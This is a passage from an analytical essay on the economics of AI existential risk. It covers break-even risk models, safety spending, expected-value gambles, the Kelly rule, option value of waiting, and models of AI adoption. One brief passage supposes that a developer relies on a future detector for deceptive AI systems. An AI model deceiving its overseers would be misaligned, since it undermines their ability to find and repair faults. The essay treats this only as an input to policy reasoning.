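In the simpler one, society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year adds 10% to consumption per person and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones calls the risk figure made up, and chose 10% growth, five times the American average of the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. People should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth the danger to their lives, which happens when

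*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

Here *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, people should keep the AI running until *v* reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which economists measure with a coefficient, γ. When γ is 1, value follows the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same value however rich people already are. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much value as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much, so in both cases the total approaches a ceiling.

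In the logarithmic case, consumption has to grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries about a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, people should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and they have run a 4% risk. With γ at 3, they should stop after 2.4 years and a 2% risk. These results assume a yearly risk of 1%, which nobody can currently tell from 2%. At 2%, *g*/*δ* is only 5. This is already below 6, so people shouldn't start at all, even in the logarithmic case.

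In the second model, the only risk comes at launch, and the break-even formula gives the cut-off exactly. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. A successful AI either raises growth to 10% or makes consumption infinite at once. It may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the break-even risks Jones found.

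| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, because people in this model already have most of what consumption can give them and would get much of the rest without AI. With Jones's inputs, a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 on a scale where the maximum is 7. Future years count for 2% less with each year that passes, half because people die and half because of discounting. A future spent entirely at the maximum is therefore worth 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI, people start one unit below the maximum, and ordinary growth shrinks the shortfall by 2% a year. The shortfall reduces the total by 1/(0.02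 + 0.02), or 25, which leaves U₀ at 325. Infinite consumption would only remove this shortfall, so the break-even risk is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%.

Halving the death rate raises the break-even risk because it adds years of life. The yearly discount falls from 2% to 1.5%, so a future at the ceiling is worth 7/0.015, or about 467, and the break-even risk rises to 1 − 325/467, or about 30%. Medicine adds the same thing that extinction takes away, years of life, and extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Nick Bostrom assumes far longer lives and arrives at a break-even risk of 97%.

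The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, which is below every cut-off in the table, so someone who trusts that forecast could go ahead under any of these assumptions. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could go ahead only if they were nearly indifferent to diminishing returns or expected AI to lengthen lives considerably.

It is hard to say which row of the table to use, because economists infer γ from choices between fairly ordinary incomes, and nobody has lived on fifty times the present average. At a γ of 1.5, the same equations give a break-even risk of about 10% for fast growth without longer lives, twice the figure at 2. Jones prefers values above 1, partly because lower ones imply that people should accept any risk short of certain annihilation in exchange for infinite consumption. He finds that unappealing, as most people would. But someone who picks a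 value function because its conclusions seem reasonable can't then treat those conclusions as independent evidence.

An advocate of going ahead could also say that the model leaves out AI's greatest benefit. AI might bring kinds of experience and understanding that no one can buy today, and the ceiling on consumption needn't apply to them. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual faces the same odds either way. Many people think extinction is much worse, and would want lower cut-offs. He also infers that poor people should accept larger gambles than rich people, since extra consumption means more to them. A single cut-off for the world therefore hides a disagreement between people at different incomes.

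### Paying to reduce the risk

A risk can be below the break-even point and still be worth spending money to reduce. Jones studies such spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), which assumes that someone will build advanced AI in any case. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

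The model's baseline is a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Safety spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable half. In the March 2025 draft, the best policy on these assumptions is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different inputs. The average optimum was 8.1% of GDP, although in a third of the runs the optimum was zero, typically because the risk was very small or the spending ineffective. These results give no weight to future generations, and including concern for a future population the size of today's raises the average to 18.4%.

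The baseline figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's value of a life. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person, but reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The draft appears to measure the value of life in years of income while counting ten years of spending as one year's. With consistent units, even the first dollar spent in the baseline case would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

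This undermines the headline numbers but not the simpler argument, since official values of life imply that removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. The crucial unknown is then how effective safety work is. The baseline assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk. If some early measures removed as much risk for 1% of GDP, or $850 per person, they would return about thirty times their cost. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending to prevent catastrophes. They distrust arguments based on the vast number of future people, because those arguments would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, which democratic governments cannot demand.

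### Double or nothing

Someone who values the future in strict proportion to its size has to accept some alarming gambles, particularly if they can be repeated. In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen described one to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022). Bankman-Fried had agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, meaning that he judged actions by the total wellbeing they produce. Cowen asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears.

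In the exchange reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), Bankman-Fried first asked to assume that the two Earths were in universes that don't interact, because otherwise people might have settled the second Earth eventually anyway, and creating it would not double the value. He otherwise accepted the hypothetical as stated. Cowen objected that Bankman-Fried would end up in nonexistence by way of the St. Petersburg paradox, which concerns a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected payout in which almost every player wins little. Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead end up with an enormously valuable existence (*Fermi paradox and the St Petersburg paradox*).

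The break-even risk for a doubling is 1 − 1/2, or 50%, so a 49% risk passes the test every time. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 times its starting value, while the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. All of the expected value comes from that case, in which there are 1,024 Earths.

FTX collapsed that November, and critics have cited the conversation as a warning they should have heeded. But one bankruptcy doesn't refute an argument. *Flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad* argues that the paradox disappears for anyone who fully accepts the premise, and that human intuitions about such cases are terrible. This argument has some merit, because many people who recoil from the bet probably don't believe the premise that 1,024 Earths are 1,024 times as good as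 one, after counting everything that matters. Those who think the present world already has 80% of the greatest possible value should refuse even the first round, because nothing could double that value.

But even people who accept the premise face a problem if the game has no last round. Whenever they plan to stop, playing one more round would have a higher expected value, but if they never stop, they lose everything with probability 1. They can avoid this only if there is a limit on the number of rounds or on how valuable the world can become.

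### The Kelly rule

A gambler who can bet part of a fortune doesn't have to risk all of it. The Kelly rule, named after the physicist John Kelly, gives the share to stake in each round so that wealth grows as fast as possible over the long run. If the gambler stakes a share *f* at Cowen's odds, the average growth of the logarithm of wealth per round is

0.51 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.49 ln(1 − *f*)

The expected logarithm of wealth is greatest when 0.51/(1 + *f*) = 0.49/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.02, so the gambler should stake 2% of current wealth in each round. Ten losses in a row would still leave 82% of the fortune. But expected wealth rises by only 0.4% over ten rounds, compared with 22% for someone who stakes everything, and a typical fortune takes about 3,500 rounds to double.

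On his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander used the Kelly rule to argue against pursuing technologies that could destroy the world, since that amounts to staking everything. Commenters replied that he had misread the rule. Given enough rounds, a Kelly gambler will almost certainly be richer than someone who stakes any other fixed share, but this doesn't take into account how large the rare wins of bolder players are. If an extra dollar is worth as much to a billionaire as to a beggar, those wins make up for all the losses, and staking everything has the higher expected value. The Kelly rule can't refute maximising expected value, because it is the result of doing so when people value wealth by its logarithm.

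The rule also assumes that the gambler knows the odds, can divide the stake and will play many times. Cowen's game allows only the whole Earth as a stake. One commenter thought that AI was different because research consists of many separate projects and society can expand it as long as the results are good. That is sensible for systems whose failures people would survive, but splitting research into small projects does not divide the stake if a single project could kill everyone.

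Taken literally, logarithmic value rules out such a project at any odds, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Someone who applied it to survival would reject even a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin. Yet in Jones's first model, people with logarithmic value accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Both cases use the same curve for survivable outcomes, but they value ruin differently. Jones gives death a value of 0 and a year of present-day life a value of 6, while the Kelly rule makes ruin infinitely worse than any other outcome. Anyone who uses the Kelly rule to argue about extinction has to defend that infinite gap, and few people live as if death were infinitely worse than everything else.

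### The Faust parameter

People can also skip the model and simply state the largest risk they would accept. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 0.02. By the break-even formula, a parameter of 0.02 implies that the answers would make the future about 2% more valuable.

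Some readers took the figure for his estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson said it wasn't, but then gave about 2% as the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least about as likely that the race would play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with extreme caution. This argument is serious because if AI prevented ruin as often as it caused it, its other benefits would come with no added risk. But "saving humanity" then has to mean preventing an extinction that would otherwise have happened and that no safer technology could have prevented. In a later post on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson wrote that its authors had seen further ahead than he had and that the least he could do was update.

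Häggström treats the 2% as a limit on the risk from AI development as a whole, which is broader than Aaronson's definition. He warns against applying it to each new model. If OpenAI's chief executive is allowed to take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he can presumably take another with GPT-6, and his competitors can do the same with their models. After 35 such releases, the chance that humanity has survived is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

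The calculation assumes that each release brings an independent risk. A defender of the 2% could reply that the releases may all share a single risk. Suppose there is a 2% chance that current training methods produce a disaster in any sufficiently capable system, and a 98% chance that they never do. The total risk then stays at 2% however many systems companies release. But surviving the early releases would be little evidence that the methods are safe if those systems were too weak to reveal the flaw. The risk per release could also rise as systems become more capable.

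The defender might add that the benefits accumulate too. If the break-even risk is 2%, each release has to make the future about 2% more valuable, and 35 such improvements roughly double its value. Together, the releases carry a 51% risk of ruin in exchange for a doubling, which is almost exactly the game Cowen offered Bankman-Fried. Anyone who would refuse that game cannot accept the 35 releases one at a time. If value has a ceiling, later releases will bring smaller improvements, and the acceptable risk has to shrink with them. Alternatively, a developer could treat 2% as the limit on the total risk of the series, which would allow each of the 35 releases a risk of about one in 1,700.

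### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Häggström gives no exact value for his own Faust parameter, but puts it far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the risk he thinks AI poses today. He would not object to a product with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. Crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since chance meetings and a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. A one-in-a-million chance is harder to judge. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Yet he hesitates to forbid the product on that ground alone, because philosophers have never agreed on how to weigh a very small probability of a very large loss.

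The problem gets worse when the calculation includes people who don't exist yet. Bostrom's conservative estimate is that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction then means an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than the present population. Other estimates, which assume that humanity settles distant galaxies, are so large that even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ means an expected loss of trillions of lives. By that reasoning, even crossing a street would be too risky. Häggström now considers future generations an impractical detour when arguing about AI, because he thinks the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act.

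The number of future people matters less to the break-even risk than these figures suggest. If success would double the value of every life, present and future, the break-even risk is 50% whether there are ten billion lives or 10¹⁶. It is far lower only if the gains go to the present generation while ruin would take away everyone's future. Doubling the value of eight billion lives out of 10¹⁶ justifies a risk of less than one in a million. For people who care about the distant future, the acceptable risk therefore depends on whether AI would improve that future or only bring forward benefits that later generations would have had anyway.

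Jones's results divide in the same way. With γ at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the break-even risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91%. This rise depends heavily on the assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so that longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In another example, with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling the lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50%.

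A ceiling on value would stop remote possibilities from dominating a decision. If the best possible future is worth only 1.25 times the present one, a 10⁻³⁰ chance of losing it is negligible. But under such a ceiling, losing a trillion future lives may be hardly worse than losing a billion, which many people find as hard to accept as letting remote possibilities dominate.

Another remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. This also deals with the opposite argument, that any delay has some tiny chance of losing an astronomically good future. But it can be abused in the same way as the Faust parameter, because a developer can divide a large risk into steps that each fall below the threshold.

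## What waiting is worth when a choice cannot be undone

The break-even risk compares going ahead today with never going ahead, but a developer can often wait and decide next year. Being able to wait can make it a mistake to act now even if acting has a positive expected value, as Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry showed in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974).

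These economists were writing about natural assets. Someone who clears an old forest for farming cannot put it back, but someone who leaves it standing can still clear it later. If people will know more in a few years about what the forest is worth, leaving it alone today has a value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. The argument holds only if the choice is irreversible and knowledge improves in time to affect it.

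### A launch with a 30% chance of failure

Suppose a company has built an AI system and has to decide whether to launch it. Compared with never launching, success is worth 100 and failure costs 200, and the chance of failure is 30%. These figures would suit someone who values the future at 200 without the system, 300 with a successful one and 0 after ruin. The break-even risk is then 1 − 200/300, or 33%, so the launch passes, though not by much:

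launch now: (0.7 × 100) − (0.3 × 200) = 10

Value next year counts for 90% as much as value this year, because people go without the benefits for a year and some die in the meantime. If the company learned nothing during the year, it would face the same gamble at the end, so waiting would be worth 0.9 × 10, or 9.

A year of laboratory work might instead reveal for certain whether the system is safe. There is a 70% chance that it is, in which case the company launches and gains 100. Otherwise it cancels the launch and loses nothing:

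wait for a perfect answer: 0.9 × (0.7 × 100) = 63

Real tests make mistakes. If a test catches 80% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of successes, a safe system exists and passes with a probability of 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. A dangerous one slips through with a probability of 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06:

wait for the test: 0.9 × (0.63 × 100 − 0.06 × 200) = 45.9

The company should therefore wait for either the perfect answer or the test, but if neither is coming it should launch now.

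*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) derives the result from an inequality. Let *v* be the value of launching. A company that will learn *v* before it decides can expect E[max(*v*, 0)], the average payoff from making the best choice for each value of *v*. A company that won't learn *v* can expect only max(E[*v*], 0), the payoff from the choice that is best on average, which is never larger. In the example, the two payoffs are 70 and 10 before discounting. The result doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the company takes every gain and loss at face value.

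The case for waiting depends on irreversibility. If the company could withdraw a failed system and limit the loss to 50, launching now would be worth 55 and waiting for the test 54, so the company should launch now.

The prospect of an answer also lowers the maximum risk of failure at which launching now is the better choice. If the chance of failure is *p*, launching now is worth 100 − 300*p* and waiting for a perfect answer is worth 90 − 90*p*, so launching now is better only if *p* is below 10/210, or 4.8%. The limit is 10.4% if the imperfect test is coming, and 33% if no new information is expected.

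### Time without information

A year's delay is worth 63 or 9, depending only on what the company learns. The OECD's guide *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* likewise warns that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve what is unknown. Anyone who proposes a pause in AI development therefore has to explain what people would learn during it, and how.

Information is also worthless if no result would change the decision. A test that still rejected 10% of safe systems but caught only 11% of dangerous ones would be slightly informative, but launching would have a positive expected value even after a rejection, since 0.07 × 100 exceeds 0.033 × 200. The company would launch whatever the result, so waiting would again be worth 9. A test that caught 14% of dangerous systems would barely justify the delay, because the delay lowers the expected value by only 1.

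A good test is worthless if the company ignores the result. In 31% of cases, the test that catches 80% of failures indicates that the company should stop. If managers have promised investors a release date and would launch anyway, the company pays for the delay and gets 9.

The original model also assumes that people learn more simply because time passes. *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) calls this "independent learning", because the learning doesn't depend on whether anyone develops the land. But some knowledge about AI may come only from using it.

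Outside finance, economists have rarely measured how much waiting is worth, and the few results in the OECD guide vary. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, respondents could have the improvement at once or decide a year later, when they would know more about its value. The cost they attached to committing early was more than 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water. A study of Costa Rican forests found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but mattered much less than conventional valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to other countries. The same could be true of AI, because a year of safety research would not settle which value function is right.

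### The investment version

Businesses face the same problem when they build something they cannot resell. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* compares an investment opportunity to a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. A firm can pay for a factory and receive its uncertain profits, but if it builds now, it gives up the right to wait. The expected profits therefore have to cover the value of that right as well as the cost of construction.

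Fisher illustrates their model with a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Suppose the factory costs 1,000 to build and a widget sells for 100 this year. From next year the price will be either 150 or 50 for good, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. The expected present value of revenue is 100 + 100/0.1, or 1,100, so building now gains 100. If the firm waits a year, it builds only if the price rises. The factory then brings in 150 + 150/0.1, or 1,650, for a gain of 650. The expected gain from waiting is half of that, discounted by a year, or about 295. This is more than the 100 from building now, so the firm should wait.

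If next year's prices rise in proportion to today's, the firm would break even at a price of 91 today, but building at once is better than waiting only if today's price reaches 156. At 156, expected revenue is about 1.7 times the cost. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) lets both costs and benefits fluctuate continuously and finds that, under ordinary assumptions, a firm may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

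A bigger upside doesn't lower the hurdle in the widget example. If the price might rise to 300 instead of 150, the firm would collect the higher price from next year onwards whether it built now or waited until then. It gains from waiting because it can avoid the bad case. The AI launch differs slightly, since a year's delay loses a tenth of the value of success. Even so, success would have to be worth 857 rather than 100 for launching now to be better than waiting for a perfect answer.

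Arrow and Fisher called their measure quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older "option value" that concerns people's dislike of risk. Fisher argued that quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's option value were equivalent, but two other economists, Mensink and Requate, showed in 2005 that they differ. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, worked out exactly how. Quasi-option value measures how much better it is to wait and learn than to wait without learning. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the amount that the chance to wait and learn adds to a now-or-never choice. For the AI launch, the figures are:

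| What the year brings | Value of waiting | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The imperfect test | 45.9 | 36.9 | 35.9 |
| A perfect answer | 63 | 54 | 53 |

The two measures are close here because waiting without news loses so little value, but confusing them can lead to the wrong decision. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays back either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, so it is worth 1 today. If value next year counts for 90% of value today, waiting to learn the outcome is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 3, or 1.35, while waiting without learning is worth 0.9. The quasi-option value is the difference, 0.45. Someone who noticed only that 0.45 is less than the 1 from going ahead today would go ahead, forgetting that the project will still be available next year. Dixit and Pindyck's measure avoids this mistake. It is 1.35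 minus 1, or 0.35, and whenever it is positive, the right decision is to wait.

### When better information favours less caution

Epstein (1980) proved in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that when a choice is all or nothing, the prospect of better information never favours the irreversible option, because only those who have waited can use the information. But many decisions are a matter of degree. A company can hand 10%, 40% or 80% of its research to AI agents, and the larger the share, the harder it may be to take back. Epstein showed that for such decisions, the prospect of better information can be a reason for less caution now.

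His condition concerns what people will believe next year. Better information makes those beliefs more extreme, so that an estimated 30% chance of failure moves towards 0 or 100%. The prospect of such information favours keeping more flexibility today if a little extra would be worth more on average across the extreme beliefs than at the moderate one between them. In that case, the marginal value of flexibility is convex in beliefs. It favours keeping less if the extra flexibility would be worth less on average, which makes the marginal value concave.

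Epstein's example of the convex case is a planner who can turn farmland into highways but not highways back into farmland. If the planner later learns that farms are valuable, an extra unpaved acre is useful. If highways turn out to be more valuable, the planner can pave the acre then, so keeping it does no harm in the second period. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land it makes sense to pave now.

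Expecting better information can also lead people to keep fewer options open. Saving keeps options open because money can't be recovered once it is spent. Yet Epstein found that a person who will soon know more about her investments saves less if her coefficient of risk aversion, γ, is above 1. Better information lets her use her savings more effectively, so she can set aside less for the future and spend more today.

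The effect can be small. Suppose a woman has 100 to spread over three periods, gives each period equal weight, and earns no interest on her first-period savings. In the second period she can invest in an asset that is equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter of its value. With γ at 2, she saves 71.1 in the first period if she must invest before learning the result, and 70.3 if she will learn it first. With γ at 0.5, she saves 71.9 in the first case and 73.8 in the second. With γ at 1, she saves the same amount in both cases.

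But values of γ above 1 are not unusual, and Jones prefers them in his models of AI risk. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product whose use might cause damage later, and asked whether expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention. They found that it does only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Prudence measures how strongly uncertainty about the future leads people to save more. For value functions with a constant γ, this condition is also equivalent to γ being below 1. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but agrees that it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one year to another.

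An AI developer could reason like the saver. If it expects to have a reliable way of detecting deceptive AI systems next year, it might hand over more work to AI agents today, because it will be better able to find and repair whatever goes wrong. This is reasonable only if the damage can be repaired, since next year's detector would come too late if the agents caused ruin this year. The argument also doesn't support publishing a model's weights, because that choice is close to all or nothing.

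### Irreversible costs of caution

Holding back can also cause irreversible losses. Economists have studied this most closely in climate policy. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, described two opposing reasons for restraint while scientists learn more. A government might cut emissions more than it otherwise would, in case the damage proves irreversible, or it might spend less on pollution controls, because it cannot recover the money if warming turns out to be mild. Because these reasons conflict, Saphores and Carr found no simple rule when uncertainty is small. When uncertainty is large enough, cutting emissions at once is the better choice in their model. That gives some support to caution, though a model of a pollutant that builds up over decades may not apply to AI.

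For AI, the irreversible losses from waiting include deaths that the system would have prevented. The launch example covers some of this loss by counting delayed payoffs at 90% of their value. If waiting did further harm, the company should still wait for a perfect answer as long as the extra loss was below 53, and for the imperfect test as long as it was below 35.9. These limits are the Dixit–Pindyck option values in the table. They are high because launching now is worth so little. If the chance of failure were 5%, launching now would be worth 85 and waiting for a perfect answer 85.5, so an extra loss of 1 would justify launching immediately.

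An average also doesn't show who is harmed by waiting and who by launching too soon. A patient who will otherwise die within the year can't benefit from a launch next year, and would lose at most a year of life if an immediate launch failed. A healthy child gives up much less by waiting a year and could lose a whole lifetime in a disaster.

A company that waits may also lose its lead. Suppose a rival's system has a 50% chance of failing and the same payoffs, so its launch would be worth −50. If the rival launches first with probability *q*, waiting for a perfect answer is worth 63(1 − *q*) − 50*q*, which is better than launching now if *q* is below 47%. Waiting for the imperfect test is better if *q* is below 37%.

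This calculation assumes that the company can prevent the rival's launch by going first. If the rival would launch anyway, the danger from its system is present in both cases and gives the company no reason to hurry. The calculation is also easy to abuse, because two equally careful companies could each believe the other is reckless and talk themselves into launching early.

### Do higher stakes justify longer deliberation?

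Higher stakes alone don't justify a longer wait, even when a decision affects all of humanity rather than a single product. They increase the value of a better decision and the loss from each year without the benefits by the same factor. If every value in the example is multiplied by a million, launching now is worth 10 million, waiting for the test 45.9 million and waiting without a test 9 million, so the ranking of the options stays the same.

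What matters instead is how fast people learn compared with how fast delay erodes the value. Suppose that the test never rejects a safe system, and that each year of research halves the chance that a dangerous one escapes detection. Launching a system that passes after *t* years is worth

0.9ᵗ × (70 − 60 × 0.5ᵗ)

This is greatest after about 2.7 years. If halving the chance of a miss takes five years of research, the best delay is about five years. If it takes fifty, the company should launch at once, because the value falls faster than the test improves. Multiplying the 100 and the 200 by the same number would not change any of the three answers.

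This is a good reply to anyone who argues for a long pause from the size of the stakes alone, but it works only if all the costs and benefits rise together. The staff and money that research takes, for example, don't depend on how important the decision is. A test that costs 40 isn't worth buying in the original example, where it adds only 35.9. If all the other figures were ten times larger, it would add 359 and be well worth buying.

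People who call AI a high-stakes technology may also mean that the possible loss is enormous and the gain is smaller. If the loss from failure is 2,000 instead of 200, launching now is worth −530, while waiting for a perfect answer is still worth 63. The imperfect test is no longer good enough, because a system that passes it has an 8.7% chance of failing, and at that risk the expected loss outweighs the gain. The company would have to keep working until it had a better test, or give up the launch.

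The stakes can also be high because the future may be long. A year's delay is a much smaller share of a million years of civilisation than of a patient's remaining life. Someone who cares equally about all generations might value success next year at 99.9% of success today. If waiting a year would bring a perfect answer, the highest risk that would justify launching now falls from 4.8% to about 0.05%. Someone who thinks mainly of people already alive might value next year's success at only 80%, which raises the limit to 9.1%.

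## Whether knowledge comes from waiting or from use

Delay is worthwhile only if people learn something during it, and two economic models of AI adoption make different assumptions about how they learn. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that evidence about the dangers of AI builds up over time however few people use it, and concludes that society should adopt AI slowly. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that people learn about harms by using AI. If a harm appears only once people use the technology, they learn nothing about it by waiting, so the need to learn can be a reason to adopt sooner.

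Both models have a planner who maximises expected value without any risk aversion, so the disagreement isn't about how much danger people should tolerate.

### Learning by waiting

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, such as spreading disinformation or helping with cyberattacks, which the model calls a disaster. If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of them cannot switch back. Nobody knows in advance whether there will be a disaster, but if one is coming, it arrives at a constant hazard rate, λ.

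Each year without a disaster is therefore mildly reassuring. If μ is the probability that a disaster lies ahead, Bayes' rule gives

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The odds of a disaster shrink by the same proportion every year. If μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, μ falls to 8.4% after 20 years and 3.3% after 40.

A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the expected loss from being trapped. That expected loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that the sector couldn't switch back, times the present value of what a trapped sector loses. A trapped sector loses the old technology's output and suffers the damage, minus whatever the new technology still produces. With a 1% chance of disaster this year and a 50% chance of being trapped, the sector should switch only if this year's gain is more than 0.5% of the present value of what it would lose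 if trapped. As μ falls and the new technology improves, more sectors pass this test, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly if the potential damage is large, because more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. Suppose a trapped sector's net loss starts at 1 a year and grows at the same rate as the technology, while the planner discounts the future at 4% a year. If the technology improves by 2.6% a year, the loss has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. At 3.8% a year, it is 1/(0.04 − 0.038), or 500. The benefits also grow, but a sector that waits a year gives up only one year of them, which is a tiny share of the total when growth is fast.

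This result assumes large damage, by which Acemoglu and Lensman mean damage at least as great as everything the sector produces with the new technology. If the damage is smaller, society will eventually want the technology even after a disaster, and faster growth then favours faster adoption.

### Forty years or sixty

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20% initial chance of disaster and an expected wait of 20 years if one is coming. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

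Under their condition, no sector should switch to the slower technology for the first 18 years. About half should have switched by year 35, and all of them by year 43. With the faster technology, the first sectors should switch after nine years, but from about year 22 fewer sectors should have switched than with the slower one, and the last should switch in year 59.

Some of the inputs have an empirical basis. The 2% growth rate is the trend in rich countries, the 4% discount rate matches a risk-free interest rate, and the two growth advantages come from the lower half of a published forecast for AI and other automation. The 20% chance of disaster is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because Acemoglu and Lensman also count lesser harms. They assume the other inputs: the 20-year wait, the trapped half of sectors, and damage of one to five times a sector's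 output.

The results depend heavily on these assumptions. The same equations would give full adoption after about 32 or 39 years if the expected wait for a disaster were 10 years, and after 51 or 90 if it were 50 years. The model also requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, since otherwise the value of the future would be infinite. This excludes the 10% growth that Jones considered, so the model is of little use for studying the explosive growth that some people expect from AI.

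Actual adoption looks much faster. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that 82% of the companies in that index mention AI adoption in their annual filings. But a company can mention AI in its filings and still be able to drop it, so this doesn't show that these companies have committed themselves.

The model does give a reason to expect firms to move too quickly, because a firm keeps the extra output from the new technology but bears only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, the damage to society is four times a sector's output, but the firm bears only twice its output. With the inputs above, firms would complete adoption in about 30 or 40 years instead of 43 or 59.

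Firms in different sectors may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, which would then be among the first to use it. A uniform tax on the technology would slow adoption in every sector without changing the order. A regulator could change the order by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until people know more, or by taxing each sector separately, but both require some knowledge of where the damage would occur.

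### Learning by use

No sector switches to the slower technology for 18 years, yet the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20% to about 9% in that time, so the fall must come from something other than use. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. They leave learning from early adopters to future work.

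Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls this "lab learning" and doubts it works for many of the harms people worry about. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

His model has two periods. In each, a planner chooses what share of the economy uses AI. Full use brings a benefit *b*, but if AI is harmful it also causes damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Smaller shares bring proportionally less of both. If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm shows up in the first period equals the share that adopted it, *x*, so use in 40% of the economy would reveal a harm 40% of the time. If nothing shows up, the probability of harm falls from μ to

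μ(1 − *x*)/(1 − μ*x*)

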